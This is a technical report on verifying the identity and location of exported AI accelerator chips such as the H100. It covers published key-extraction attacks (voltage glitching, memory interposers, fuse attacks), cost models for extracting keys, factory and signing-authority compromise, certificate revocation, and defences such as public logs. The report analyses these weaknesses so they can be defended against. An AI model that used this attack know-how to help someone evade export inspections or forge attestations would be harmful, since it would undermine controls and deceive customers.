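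Supporters have attached the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip-security amendment that Huizenga (2026), one of its Republican sponsors, offered to the House version in June would also have the Commerce Department begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version already contained the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to keep it in the final package. As reported then, it would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

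## When a key is extracted from a chip

A relay works only while the genuine chip is running and can reach the verifier. An owner who copies the device identity key out of the chip needs neither the chip nor the connection, because a laptop can use the copied key to produce signatures that the verifier can't distinguish from the chip's.

### What a copied identity key allows

An H100's device identity key signs the certificate for its attestation key, so someone with a copy of the identity key can generate a new attestation key on a laptop and certify it. The certificates above it are public, so the laptop can present a complete chain leading back to NVIDIA's real root. It can then sign a response to any nonce as that H100, and report the approved measurements for firmware that the chip has never run.

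A copy of the key also defeats two of the defences against relays. A timing check only limits how far away the key can be, so the thief can pass it by putting the laptop next to the verifier's server. A signed key exchange shows only that the other end of an encrypted session has the key. A dishonest cloud operator with a copy could open the session on an ordinary computer, read the customer's data, and have an unprotected GPU do the work at normal speed.

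An owner who has sold 100 chips needs to extract all 100 keys to deceive an inspector who has a list of the expected key for each slot. A cloud customer who accepts any genuine H100 lacks this protection, because any number of fake machines can use one stolen key until somebody notices.

### What a firmware update repairs

How far an update helps depends on which secret the thief has.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can do | What a firmware update repairs |
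|---|---|---|
| H100 attestation key | Sign reports under the chip's existing certificate | The chip gets a new key, if the update changes firmware that the key depends on |
| Device identity key | Certify new attestation keys for any firmware | Nothing |
| DICE unique device secret (UDS) | Calculate the keys for every past and future firmware version | Nothing |

The certificate for the attestation key contains a firmware identifier, which a thief can't change without the device identity key. The thief can therefore forge reports only for that firmware, but can lie about anything the identifier doesn't cover, such as settings. After a firmware update, the stolen key still works with any verifier that accepts the old firmware.

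The difference between the last two rows shows up in Google's version of DICE, which calculates the device's private key from the UDS with a one-way function. Someone who steals only the private key can't work back to the UDS, so they can't calculate the firmware layers' secrets or decrypt data the device has sealed. They can certify a made-up layer key, but it won't match the real chip's. A chip with unchanged firmware calculates the same layer keys at every start, so a verifier that had recorded the real key would notice the mismatch.

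The same check might work for the H100, whose attestation key also seems to stay the same until its firmware changes. The check would fail if the H100 calculates that key from the device identity key, because the thief could then calculate it too. NVIDIA hasn't documented whether it does.

### Ways to get a key out

Published attacks on processors fall into four classes.

| Class | Access | Equipment in published cases | Effect on the chip |
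|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | Control of the server's software | None | Usually none |
| Side channel | The memory slots, or in some cases only the server's software | $50 to $1,000 for memory taps | None reported |
| Induced fault | Wires on the motherboard | About $42 | Crashes that a restart clears |
| Physical probing | The inside of the package | A specialised laboratory | High risk of permanent damage |

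A firmware flaw lets an attacker read a secret or run code that has access to it. The flaw can be in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of ÆPIC Leak, in which an Intel processor failed to clear part of an internal register. This let an attacker using only software extract secrets from protected programs and forge attestations.

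In a side-channel attack, the attacker watches something that varies with the secret, such as power use, timing or encrypted memory traffic. The attacker doesn't have to see the private key directly. In an ECDSA signature, *s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k*, so anyone who learns the random number *k* behind a single signature can calculate

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r*

An attacker can induce a fault that causes the chip to make an error at a chosen moment, such as skipping a check. In physical probing, the attacker opens the package and reads the secret from the silicon or its wiring.

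### Keys taken from server processors

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes a fault attack on the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's server chips that manages protected virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. The processor's read-only start-up code checks the public key that it will use to approve firmware. By briefly lowering the supply voltage during this check, the researchers got the code to accept their own key, and could then run their own firmware.

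The researchers used a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. A failed attempt only meant a restart, so they could try about 1,100 times an hour. Once they had found the right settings, the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on AMD's Zen 1 generation and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The Zen 3 average is rough because it comes from six successes in 4,653 attempts. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took less than four hours. As proof, they published signatures over their paper's title, and anyone can check them with public keys from AMD's server.

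An attacker doesn't need physical access to the victim's machine. They could buy an AMD processor, extract its key, and use that key to deceive a customer whose virtual machine runs elsewhere.

WireTap (2025) was a side-channel attack on SGX, an Intel technology that protects parts of a program. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue inserted a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. According to Keysight (2025), the researchers wrote known values to memory, recorded the encrypted form of each, and used the resulting dictionary to recover the key that signs SGX attestations. This took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying the machine was "in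 fully trusted status" at the time.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that interferes with memory traffic instead of only recording it. Intel says the device made different addresses point to the same memory, which let the researchers read and write data protected by SGX. Intel also says both methods can be used against SGX attestation keys. The interposers for the two projects cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight.

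Both attacks exploit the same repetition in the processor's memory encryption that TEE.fail later exploited. Sakurai notes that Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

*SGX.fail* describes SGX as unusual among such technologies because Intel can recover from a compromise through microcode updates and its system for issuing attestation keys. This helps when an update can fix the flaw, but an update can't redesign the encryption engine.

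### NVIDIA's threat model

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 covers some of these attacks. According to Nertney, it includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, the reinstallation of old software, attacks on cryptography and replayed data, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nertney's example of a basic physical attack is an interposer on the PCIe connection between the processor and the GPU, or on the server's DDR memory. Neither interposer should be able to leak data or code.

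The H100 encrypts PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, an algorithm that takes a 96-bit value as well as a key. This value changes with every message, so the same data doesn't encrypt to the same result twice, and an attacker can't build a dictionary like WireTap's.

The DDR memory belongs to the processor, and Intel and AMD treat interposers on it as out of scope, as their replies to TEE.fail showed. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, also excludes voltage glitches and opened chips from the threat model. According to the primer, attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM "confirm rather than refute" this choice. For H100 customers, one of NVIDIA's stated goals therefore depends on processor makers that have declined to adopt that goal.

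Nertney's white paper doesn't define a sophisticated physical attack, so it is unclear whether a $42 voltage glitch counts as one. The glitch is cheap, but it requires soldering and precise timing.

NVIDIA's threat model gives an inspector little assurance, because it excludes attacks that an owner could use to deceive the inspector. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package because these are likely to destroy the silicon. They don't estimate how likely, though this greatly affects the cost of extracting a key.

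### No public extraction from an H100

No one appears to have publicly reported extracting a device identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that use electromagnetic emissions, shared caches, injected code and weak isolation between users, but don't describe any as recovering a device key.

Some of the methods that worked on server processors wouldn't transfer directly to the H100. A memory interposer fits between a processor and its removable memory modules, but the H100's main memory is inside the package. If the finished chip matches NVIDIA's patents, only one security engine can read the identity key, so the key wouldn't need to appear in main memory. A fault attack on start-up code seems more likely to transfer, since the H100 also starts from read-only code that checks signatures.

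Gu and colleagues looked for exposed parts of the H100 by checking its whole 16-megabyte window of control registers, which software uses to operate the GPU, in about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers do. Nothing in the test suggests that the registers lead to the key.

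The lack of a public extraction is only modest evidence that the key is safe. NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant design closed, which slows researchers down, and a government or a smuggler who succeeded would have good reason not to publish. A known weakness can also go years without a public attack. AMD disclosed a flaw in its Milan server processors in 2021, and a working public attack on it came only in 2026.

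### The cost of one usable key

Suppose an attempt to extract a key costs *c*, the chip is worth *V*, and each attempt destroys the chip with probability *p*. If the chip survives, the attacker gets the key and still has a working chip. An attacker then needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts per key on average and destroys *p*/(1 − *p*) chips along the way, so the expected cost per key is

(*c* + *pV*) / (1 − *p*)

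The table assumes a chip worth $30,000. All the values are invented, because nobody has published real ones for the H100.

| Chance of destroying the chip | Cost per key if an attempt costs $100 | Cost per key if an attempt costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $404 | $5,354 |
| 10% | $3,444 | $8,889 |
| 50% | $30,200 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $271,000 | $320,000 |

Attempts cost more than ruined chips only when *c* is larger than *pV*. For a $30,000 chip, the chance of destruction must be below about 17% if an attempt costs $5,000, and below about 0.3% if it costs $100. When the chance is much higher, most of the money goes on ruined chips, and cheaper equipment hardly helps. Packaging that breaks the chip when someone opens it could therefore deter an owner more than making the attack slower or more expensive.

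Suppose a smuggler can sell a chip abroad for *G* more than it's worth at home. Extracting the key first, so that a laptop can answer in the chip's place, pays only if the cost per key is below *G*, which means

*p* < (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *V*)

With a gain of $20,000 and attempts costing $5,000, the smuggler makes money only if fewer than 30% of attempts destroy the chip.

Destroyed chips would also attract attention if extraction often failed. If half of all attempts fail, an owner who wants 100 keys destroys about 100 chips and has to explain why they no longer respond. At the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would lose only about 45 in a normal year. If only 10% of attempts fail, the owner would destroy about 11 chips, and an inspector could easily mistake those losses for ordinary breakdowns.

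Someone who wants to deceive cloud customers needs only the key, so even a method that always ruins the chip is useful. If the method recovers the key with probability *q*, each key costs (*c* + *V*)/*q* on average, or $70,000 when *c* is $5,000 and *q* is one half. That could be a small price for reading other companies' data, since one key can serve many fake machines.

The formulas leave out the cost of developing the attack, which could include months of work and many ruined chips. If development costs *D* and the attacker extracts *n* keys, it adds *D*/*n* to the cost of each key, which matters much less when the attacker extracts ten thousand keys than when they extract one.

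### One flaw that exposes a whole generation

Chips of the same model have different keys but the same circuits and read-only code. An attack that depends on wiring up each server has to be repeated for every key. If preparing each machine took four hours, as it did for the Zen 3 processor, preparing 100 would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An attacker who can exploit a flaw through software avoids most of this work.

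Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found such a flaw in Milan, AMD's first generation of server processors with the SEV-SNP protection. AMD had designed SEV-SNP to recover from stolen keys. Older AMD processors signed with a fixed key, which no firmware update could repair. In SEV-SNP the signing key depends on the firmware's security version. Leaving out some padding, and treating the firmware as a single component, the processor starts from a fused root seed, *s*(255), and repeatedly calculates

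*s*(*v* − 1) = H(*s*(*v*))

until it reaches the installed version. Version 5 gets the root seed hashed 250 times, and version 4 gets it hashed 251 times. Someone who steals version 4's secret would have to reverse a hash to get version 5's, so a patch does lock the thief out. But someone with the root seed can calculate the secret for any version.

Shen and Qin obtained the root seed using only software. They used the flaw in the processor's read-only code that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They then found that the processor blocked reading of the fuses holding the seed but still allowed writing to them, which made possible the bit-by-bit attack that fuse locks are meant to prevent. AMD had designed error checks that could have limited the attack, but they were switched off.

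This method takes 256 restarts for each processor. At five minutes per restart, that would take about 21 hours, but a script could run it on many servers at once. The attacker still has to control each processor whose key they want. That requirement would not stop an owner of 10,000 processors who is under inspection, because the owner controls all of them.

AMD replied that it didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack relies on the flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does require that flaw, but AMD can't change the read-only code in processors it has sold. It had responded to the flaw by letting customers check the firmware version in the attestation report. However, someone with the root seed can forge that version.

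Shen and Qin, like Buhren and Krachenfels, suggest a remedy like DICE for future processors. AMD's scheme mixes in a version number that the firmware itself carries, so an attacker who gets a modified version accepted can label it 255 and receive the equivalent of the root seed. DICE would instead mix in a hash of the modified firmware and produce a useless secret. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and the processor could no longer produce keys for older versions when a customer needs them. DICE also wouldn't help if an attacker could induce a fault that stopped the chip from locking away its root secret.

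### Detecting one identity in two places

If a copied key and the original chip both answer challenges, someone who sees both answers can detect the duplication. The same key might be used for two slots, from two countries within minutes, or in two sessions at once, which an H100 in confidential mode doesn't allow.

Cloud customers see only their own checks, so NVIDIA's remote attestation service is better placed to make this comparison. The service stores nonces for 24 hours, which catches some replays, but a laptop using the extracted key and the original chip would both pass if they answered different nonces. Nertney doesn't describe any check for one identity appearing too often or in places too far apart. Such a check would need careful design, because several customers can legitimately attest the same rented GPU on the same day.

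Security keys for logging in to websites often include a counter that goes up with each signature. If the verifier sees the count go backwards, two devices are probably using the same key. A chip could put such a counter in its reports, but someone who has extracted the key can sign reports with any count, so the counter helps only if the real chip keeps producing reports.

The main weakness of all these checks is that a smuggled GPU training models in ordinary mode never needs to attest, so the copy at the declared site is the only one that does. Extraction can also remove the original from the comparison. Shen and Qin's bit-by-bit method leaves every bit of the seed burned, so the processor can no longer sign with its certified key.

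Customs officers who seize a GPU can test whether its key has been copied. If the GPU's declared site is still answering challenges with that key, they can switch the GPU off and have the inspector challenge the site again. If the answers continue, someone has copied the key. If they stop, the owner was probably relaying challenges to the chip.

### Making the key harder to extract

A chip can look for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, shut down or destroy its key. Buhren and Krachenfels note that smartcards commonly monitor their own supply voltage, and cite an NVIDIA patent for a circuit in which different parts of a chip monitor one another's voltage and raise an alarm. They consider the circuit promising but warn that some voltage changes might cause an error without triggering the alarm. The patent doesn't show that NVIDIA built the circuit into the H100.

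The paper rejects two simpler fixes. Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator wouldn't work, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip wouldn't stop an attacker from inducing errors with electromagnetic pulses. The paper also suggests writing the start-up code to check important decisions twice, which makes faults less likely to succeed but slows the code down.

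Limiting the number of attempts could help too. On Zen 3, about one attempt in 775 succeeded even with the best settings. If a chip permanently disabled its key after 100 failed firmware checks, an attacker with those settings would have only about a 12% chance of success. The maker would have to be confident that corrupted files or failing memory wouldn't trigger the limit, because a false alarm would leave an honest owner with an expensive GPU that could no longer prove its identity.

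Destroying the key when someone opens the package is harder. Sensors need power to react, so an unpowered chip in a crate would need a battery or a material that ruins the key when disturbed. Neither protects against firmware flaws, which can be exploited without opening the package, as in the software attack on Milan.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) also protects against only some attacks. The chip has to reconstruct the secret to use it, and an attacker can then extract it through firmware flaws, side channels or induced faults. A PUF therefore protects much better against examination of a powered-off chip than against attacks on a running one.

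### Adding a secret after delivery

Caliptra's owner-burned random bits and the hidden input in Google's profile both let an owner give a chip a new secret when it arrives, to protect against anyone who copied the old one earlier. But the hidden input in Google's profile doesn't affect the device's own key pair, which depends only on the UDS. A thief with the UDS can still sign a certificate for a false layer key, so the new secret helps only verifiers who have recorded the keys the chip produced after the change. Google also advises against using the hidden input at the first, hardware level.

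The method does little against an owner who extracts the key after delivery. If an inspector sends fresh random bits to slot 417, where a laptop with a copied root secret has replaced the chip, the laptop receives the bits and calculates the same new key that the chip would have. To exclude the laptop, the inspector would have to load the bits directly into the chip, but an inspector at the slot could already see that the GPU was missing.

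## When the factory step or a signing authority is compromised

An attacker who extracts keys from finished chips gets one identity per chip. An attacker who compromises the factory's machines, or the authority that signs the certificates, could obtain thousands of working identities without opening any chips.

### Ways for provisioning to fail

The simplest failure is a leftover copy of an injected key. Anyone who holds the copy can do everything a thief who extracted the key could do, and the chip shows no damage. Generating keys from weak random numbers has the same effect without a break-in.

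The authority can also certify a key that isn't in any chip, because it accepts whatever the trusted tester sends. Malicious software on the tester could generate a key pair, send a correctly signed request for it, and get back a genuine certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

A thief who steals the authority's signing key doesn't need the tester. Makers normally keep such keys in hardware security modules that sign without releasing the key, so an intruder is more likely to gain use of the key than a copy of it. A module can count its signatures, and during clean-up the maker can compare that count with its records. But someone with a copy of the key can sign on a private machine and leave no trace at the maker.

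A government could order a maker to do any of this and to keep the order secret. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has received such an order, but an inspector from a rival state would have to consider the possibility because NVIDIA is subject to US law.

| What goes wrong | Genuine chips affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies one chip's key | One | That chip's identity |
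| The authority certifies a key held outside any chip | None | One fake chip per certificate |
| A machine retains the keys it injected | Every chip it handled in that period | All of their identities |
| One machine produces weak random numbers | Every chip provisioned with it | Any identity the attacker can calculate |
| A thief copies a facility's issuing key | Every chip it certified, if the maker revokes it | Unlimited fake chips |
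| The chip's own key-generation circuit is weak | Every chip of that design | Any identity the attacker can calculate |
| A thief copies the maker's product-level key | Every chip of that model, if the maker revokes it | Unlimited fakes and fake factories |
| A thief copies the root key | Every device under the root | Unlimited fakes of any product |

A compelled maker could cause any of these, from one false identity to all of them.

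### Why a wrongly issued certificate passes

If NVIDIA's factory authority mistakenly certifies a key held on a laptop, the laptop can answer any challenge, just as it could with an extracted key. Every signature passes verification, and the status service does not report a revocation because nobody has noticed the mistake.

The certificate is genuine and the verifier has checked it correctly, but the implied claim that the key is in an H100 is false. Evidence of this has to come from outside the check, such as more certificates than chips, the same identity in two places, or a physical inspection of the rack.

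The timing test by Alpay and Alpay is one such outside check because it does not use a manufacturer's key, but an attacker could fool it with a saved timing map.

### Earlier failures

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret seed, and the customer's server needs the same seed to check them. In an open letter in March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, told customers that intruders had taken information related to SecurID from RSA's systems, but RSA didn't disclose exactly what they took. In June it confirmed that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a defence company.

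About 40 million tokens were in use. Customers couldn't change the seed inside a token, so RSA offered replacements. Its owner, EMC, put the cost of the response at $66 million in one quarter. Owners of H100s would have the same problem if copies of the chips' keys leaked from the factory, but an H100 costs far more to replace than a token.

The second case was a flaw in how chips generated keys. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, examined a code library that security chips from the German company Infineon had used since 2012 or earlier. The flaw, now known as ROCA, affected RSA keys (named after the same founders as the company). An RSA public key is the product *N* of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, the library built every prime in the form

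*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes and only *k* and *a* are random. In a 2048-bit key, that leaves each prime with roughly 300 random bits, when a sound method would use about a thousand. If *q* has the exponent *b*, multiplying the two primes gives

*N* mod *M* = 65537^(*a*+*b*) mod *M*

so the public key itself carries a fingerprint of the flaw, which a laptop can check in microseconds. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and an attacker can divide that work among thousands of cores.

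An estimated tens of millions of devices or more were affected. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards in November 2017. It could repair the cards remotely because their chips could generate a new key of a different type. A key fixed in fuses can't be replaced this way.

The flaw had been present for at least five years in products that passed FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the standard the H100 passed. Outsiders found it by studying public keys. Elliptic-curve keys like the H100's don't have this weakness, but to look for others, researchers would need a large collection of the chips' certificates, which NVIDIA doesn't publish.

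Android phones are the closest parallel, since they also sign attestation reports with a factory-installed key. Google required manufacturers to put the same key in at least 100,000 phones so that a signature wouldn't identify one person. Keys have leaked repeatedly, and people who modify their phones trade the keys online so that the phones still attest as genuine. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a shared key also makes every unmodified phone in the batch fail attestation.

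Google described its remedy in a 2022 post on its security blog. The factory records only a public key from each phone, and the phone later downloads short-lived certificates over the internet. If a certificate's key leaks, the certificate soon expires. The factory also holds no file of private keys that an attacker could steal.

NVIDIA has also had signing keys stolen, though not the ones it uses for attestation. In 2022, intruders leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Malware writers then signed their files to look like NVIDIA's, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. All the malware seen at the time used a certificate that had expired in 2014. Windows still accepted it because Microsoft had exempted drivers with certificates from before 29 July 2015 so that old devices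 would keep working.

### How NVIDIA revokes a certificate

NVIDIA runs an online service based on the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service launched in July 2023 and covered the H100's device certificates and reference files. Certificates for NVSwitch chips were added in August 2024.

The verifier sends an identifier for each certificate and gets back a signed status of good, revoked or unknown. Each answer is valid for a limited time, one day in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. The verifier can add a nonce to the request, separate from the one it sends to the GPU, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer. By default, the verifier requires a "good" status and a matching nonce, according to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*.

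Revocation matters more for chips than for reference files because chip certificates last much longer. The sample results in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* show reference file certificates that expire in 2026 and 2027, and a GPU certificate chain that expires on the last day of 9999. NVIDIA can let an old reference file lapse, but a stolen device key stays usable until NVIDIA revokes its certificate.

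The standard also has a "hold", a temporary revocation that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA uses a hold on a reference file's certificate to mark early-access drivers and firmware. The check fails by default, but a customer can change a setting to accept such files. The attestation result also has a warning field for certificates on hold. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* documents the setting only for reference files, so the setting doesn't appear to let a customer accept a GPU whose own certificate is on hold.

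Using "hold" for unfinished software seems unwise. If NVIDIA put a reference file on hold because it suspected a theft, customers who had changed the setting to try early software would also accept the suspect file.

If a GPU's certificate chain is revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the "current device or software and obtain a replacement". A revoked reference file is less serious, because the user can switch to another driver or firmware version. Anyone who suspects a theft can use the "Report Compromise" page that NVIDIA (2023) lists on its certificate site.

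A status check may not detect a certificate forged with a stolen issuing key. In NVIDIA's example, the status request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number and doesn't include the chip's public key. A thief can copy the serial number from a genuine chip's certificate onto a forged one, and the service then returns the genuine chip's status, which is "good". If NVIDIA revokes that serial number, both the fake and the genuine chip fail the check.

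### Revoking a factory's authority, worked through

Suppose one issuing authority has certified 400,000 H100s (an invented figure), and NVIDIA discovers that a thief has copied the authority's signing key. NVIDIA can't list the forged certificates for revocation because the thief made them elsewhere, so it revokes the authority's certificate.

All 400,000 chips now fail attestation, because the verifier checks the status of each certificate in the chain. Cloud customers who need confidential mode can't use those GPUs. Customers who train models in ordinary mode notice nothing, since their GPUs never attest. An inspector sees thousands of data-centre slots with genuine chips fail on the same day as the fakes, which could help a smuggler hide missing chips.

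If everyone followed the advice to get a replacement, it would cost $12 billion at $30,000 a chip. Nearly all of that would be wasted, because the thief has the authority's key, not the chips' keys. NVIDIA could create a new authority and use it to sign new certificates for the same public keys, which the company says it keeps. At around a kilobyte each, the certificates would take up about 400 megabytes, and customers could download them from NVIDIA's Device Identity Service. NVIDIA hasn't published a procedure for reissuing certificates this way.

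If the thief had stolen copies of the chips' own keys, new certificates would not help, because a copied key would match the new certificate as well as the old one. Replacing the chips would then be the right advice.

NVIDIA can limit the damage in advance by dividing its chips among more issuing authorities. For the TPMs in its switch trays, NVIDIA describes several issuing authorities at each manufacturing facility. If the 400,000 chips were divided evenly among eight authorities, revoking one would affect 50,000. NVIDIA lists issuing authorities 01, 02, 10 and 17 for Vera Rubin switch trays. The gaps in the numbering may mean nothing, but an outsider can't tell whether other authorities exist.

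No status service can revoke the root certificate, because there is no higher authority. NVIDIA's verification software includes a copy of that certificate, so NVIDIA would have to release new software to replace a compromised root, and anyone who didn't install the update would keep accepting forgeries.

### Verifiers without a network connection

A verifier on an isolated network, even NVIDIA's local verifier, can't check whether a certificate is still valid. If a network error persists, NVIDIA's software stops and returns an error code, according to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for all versions of the software. That is the safe choice, but it means that a lasting network outage stops attestation.

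The alternative is to store status answers in advance. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that keeps reference files and status answers on the customer's premises. It is available to organisations that reach an agreement with NVIDIA. A stored answer can't reflect anything that happened after NVIDIA signed it. If NVIDIA signs an answer valid for one day at six on Monday morning and revokes the certificate at nine, a verifier using the stored answer can accept the stolen key for another 21 hours. The gap could last 30 days at a site that updates its copy once a month and ignores the expiry time.

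Stored answers also can't contain a fresh nonce, so the customer has to turn off the nonce check. An attacker who saved a "good" answer before the revocation could then replay it. When the check is off, NVIDIA recommends fetching answers over an encrypted web connection, which partly reduces the risk.

NVIDIA's terms of use (NVIDIA, 2026) require cloud companies that store its answers for their customers to publish how often they update them, warn that NVIDIA may have newer information, and pass on revocations promptly. The companies also may not stop customers from going directly to NVIDIA. These duties help honest parties, but a dishonest operator could break them without the customer noticing.

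A downloadable list of revoked certificates is easier to carry into an isolated site than thousands of individual answers from an online status service, but the site still has to replace the list regularly. A ConnectX-7 reference-file certificate shown on the IETF wiki gives addresses for both a list and the online service.

### How much depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA issues the H100's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the list of correct measurements, reports whether certificates have been revoked, and writes the usual verification software. Even the local GPU verifier that Intel offers gets its reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA.

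NVIDIA signs the reference files for its network devices under a separate root, so a thief who stole a factory's issuing key couldn't also use it to approve malicious firmware. Error codes for the remote attestation service refer to an enclave and a "Nitro attestation document", which suggests that part of the service runs in one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, isolated virtual machines that can prove what code they run. That would make it harder for an NVIDIA administrator to alter a verdict.

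These divisions protect against a thief or a rogue employee who gets into one system, but offer little protection against the company as a whole or a government that can give it orders. Such a government could have NVIDIA certify a false chip and approve special firmware for it, and the status service would report nothing wrong. The government could also use revocation as a sanction. If NVIDIA reported a foreign cloud company's chips as revoked, that company's customers would see their checks fail and have no independent way to tell whether a key had leaked.

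NVIDIA also controls access to the services. It announced in a notice that from 15 August 2025 users would need a key linked to an account, and that it would slow down requests without one. Commercial use requires a paid licence. An inspector who relied on these services would be a customer of the company whose chips they were inspecting.

The terms of use also list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data that NVIDIA may collect to provide the service. A key pair includes the private key, which is supposed never to leave the chip. The phrase probably means the public key, but the careless wording is unhelpful because customers can't inspect the factory.

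### Public logs and production counts

One proposed remedy is a public log of every certificate a maker issues. The web already has such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log's operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. With four certificates whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the final value is

*R* = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) )

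To show that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). Anyone can then recalculate *R* and compare it with the published value. For four million chips the proof needs only 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. If independent organisations also sign each new *R*, the operator can't show different logs to different people or delete an entry unnoticed.

If certificates are recorded in a public log, verifiers can reject any that aren't in it. A thief who copied an issuing key would have to add the forged certificates to the log, where NVIDIA could see them, and a chipmaker acting under secret orders would have to leave a public record.

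The log would also make recovery much easier. In the example of the 400,000 chips, verifiers could use the log to identify the certificates that existed before the theft, continue to accept those, and reject the rest. Honest owners would need to do nothing. Verifiers couldn't rely on the dates in the certificates themselves, because the thief chooses the date on each forgery.

Logs of website certificates work partly because a site's owner can spot a certificate it never requested. A chip that doesn't exist has no owner to notice a false certificate. If malicious software on a tester obtains 500 false certificates, the log will list all 500 among the real ones.

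Production counts can reveal wrongly issued certificates. Suppose a factory provisions 203,000 GPUs, scraps 3,000 that fail a later test, and ships 200,000. It should have issued 203,000 certificates and revoked 3,000. If the log has 203,500, the extra 500 need an explanation. Revoking the scrapped chips' certificates matters too, because a fake could use a key copied from a scrapped chip, and no real chip in use would have the same identity.

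The chip count should come from someone other than the authority being checked, such as the foundry, the packaging company or the memory supplier. Their figures would have to be accurate, since an error of 1% would hide about 2,000 false certificates. Makers may also resist a public log, since it reveals how many chips they produce even if it shows only hashes.

Neither measure reveals copied keys. A factory that secretly kept every private key would have a perfect log and matching counts.

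### A second signer and keys added later

A second organisation could sign each chip's certificate, and verifiers could require both signatures. A thief would then need both signing keys, and a government would need authority over both organisations. But the second signer must have its own evidence. If it signs whatever the factory's tester sends, a false request will deceive both signers. It would need to have staff on the test floor or examine the chips after they leave it.

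The owner-issued certificates in the Open Compute Project's draft on device identity are one form of second signature. The owner relies on the maker's certificates, perhaps supported by delivery records, only when enrolling a chip. If someone later steals the maker's key, verifiers that use the owner's root can still trust the chips already enrolled. The draft also allows several signers for one device, so an inspector and a data centre could each certify the same chip.

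The draft fixes a gap in the standard SPDM command for requesting a new certificate. With the standard command, the chip signs the request only with the key being certified, so the owner can't tell which device sent it. Under the draft, the chip also signs the request with an attestation key that already has a certificate, and includes a nonce from the owner. The draft doesn't cover revocation, and several of its sections are still empty.

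According to NVIDIA, the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 can already store a customer's certificate chain beside NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's verifier rejects any H100 chain that doesn't have exactly five certificates, so an owner can't simply add another. An inspector can still sign a separate file containing the H100's public key and check it with their own software. The list of expected keys described earlier for spotting swapped chips would serve the same purpose, as long as the inspector recorded the keys in person.

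A second signature doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the chip's key. To stop them, the owner has to add a new secret after the chip leaves the factory. Caliptra allows this by letting the owner burn random bits into the chip. NVIDIA documents no such feature for the H100.

| Remedy | Copies of chip keys | False requests from a tester | Stolen issuing key | Maker under secret orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
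| Public log | No help | Records them without exposing them | Exposes forgeries | Forces a public record |
| Production counts | No help | Expose extra certificates | Help only with a log | Help if outsiders do the counting |
| Second signer | No help | Helps if the signer examines the chips | Helps | Helps if the signer is outside the government's reach |
| Secret added after delivery | Helps | Helps if someone adds it in person | Protects chips already enrolled | Helps if the chip's design is honest |

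The log and the second signer would be the easiest to introduce, since neither requires new silicon and both could cover chips already in use. An added secret requires fuses that the maker left blank for the purpose, so it can protect only chips designed for it. A cloud company can add its own secret when the chips arrive. An inspector who suspects the owner would have to add one before the owner takes delivery, and would have to trust that the chip doesn't disclose it through an undocumented function.
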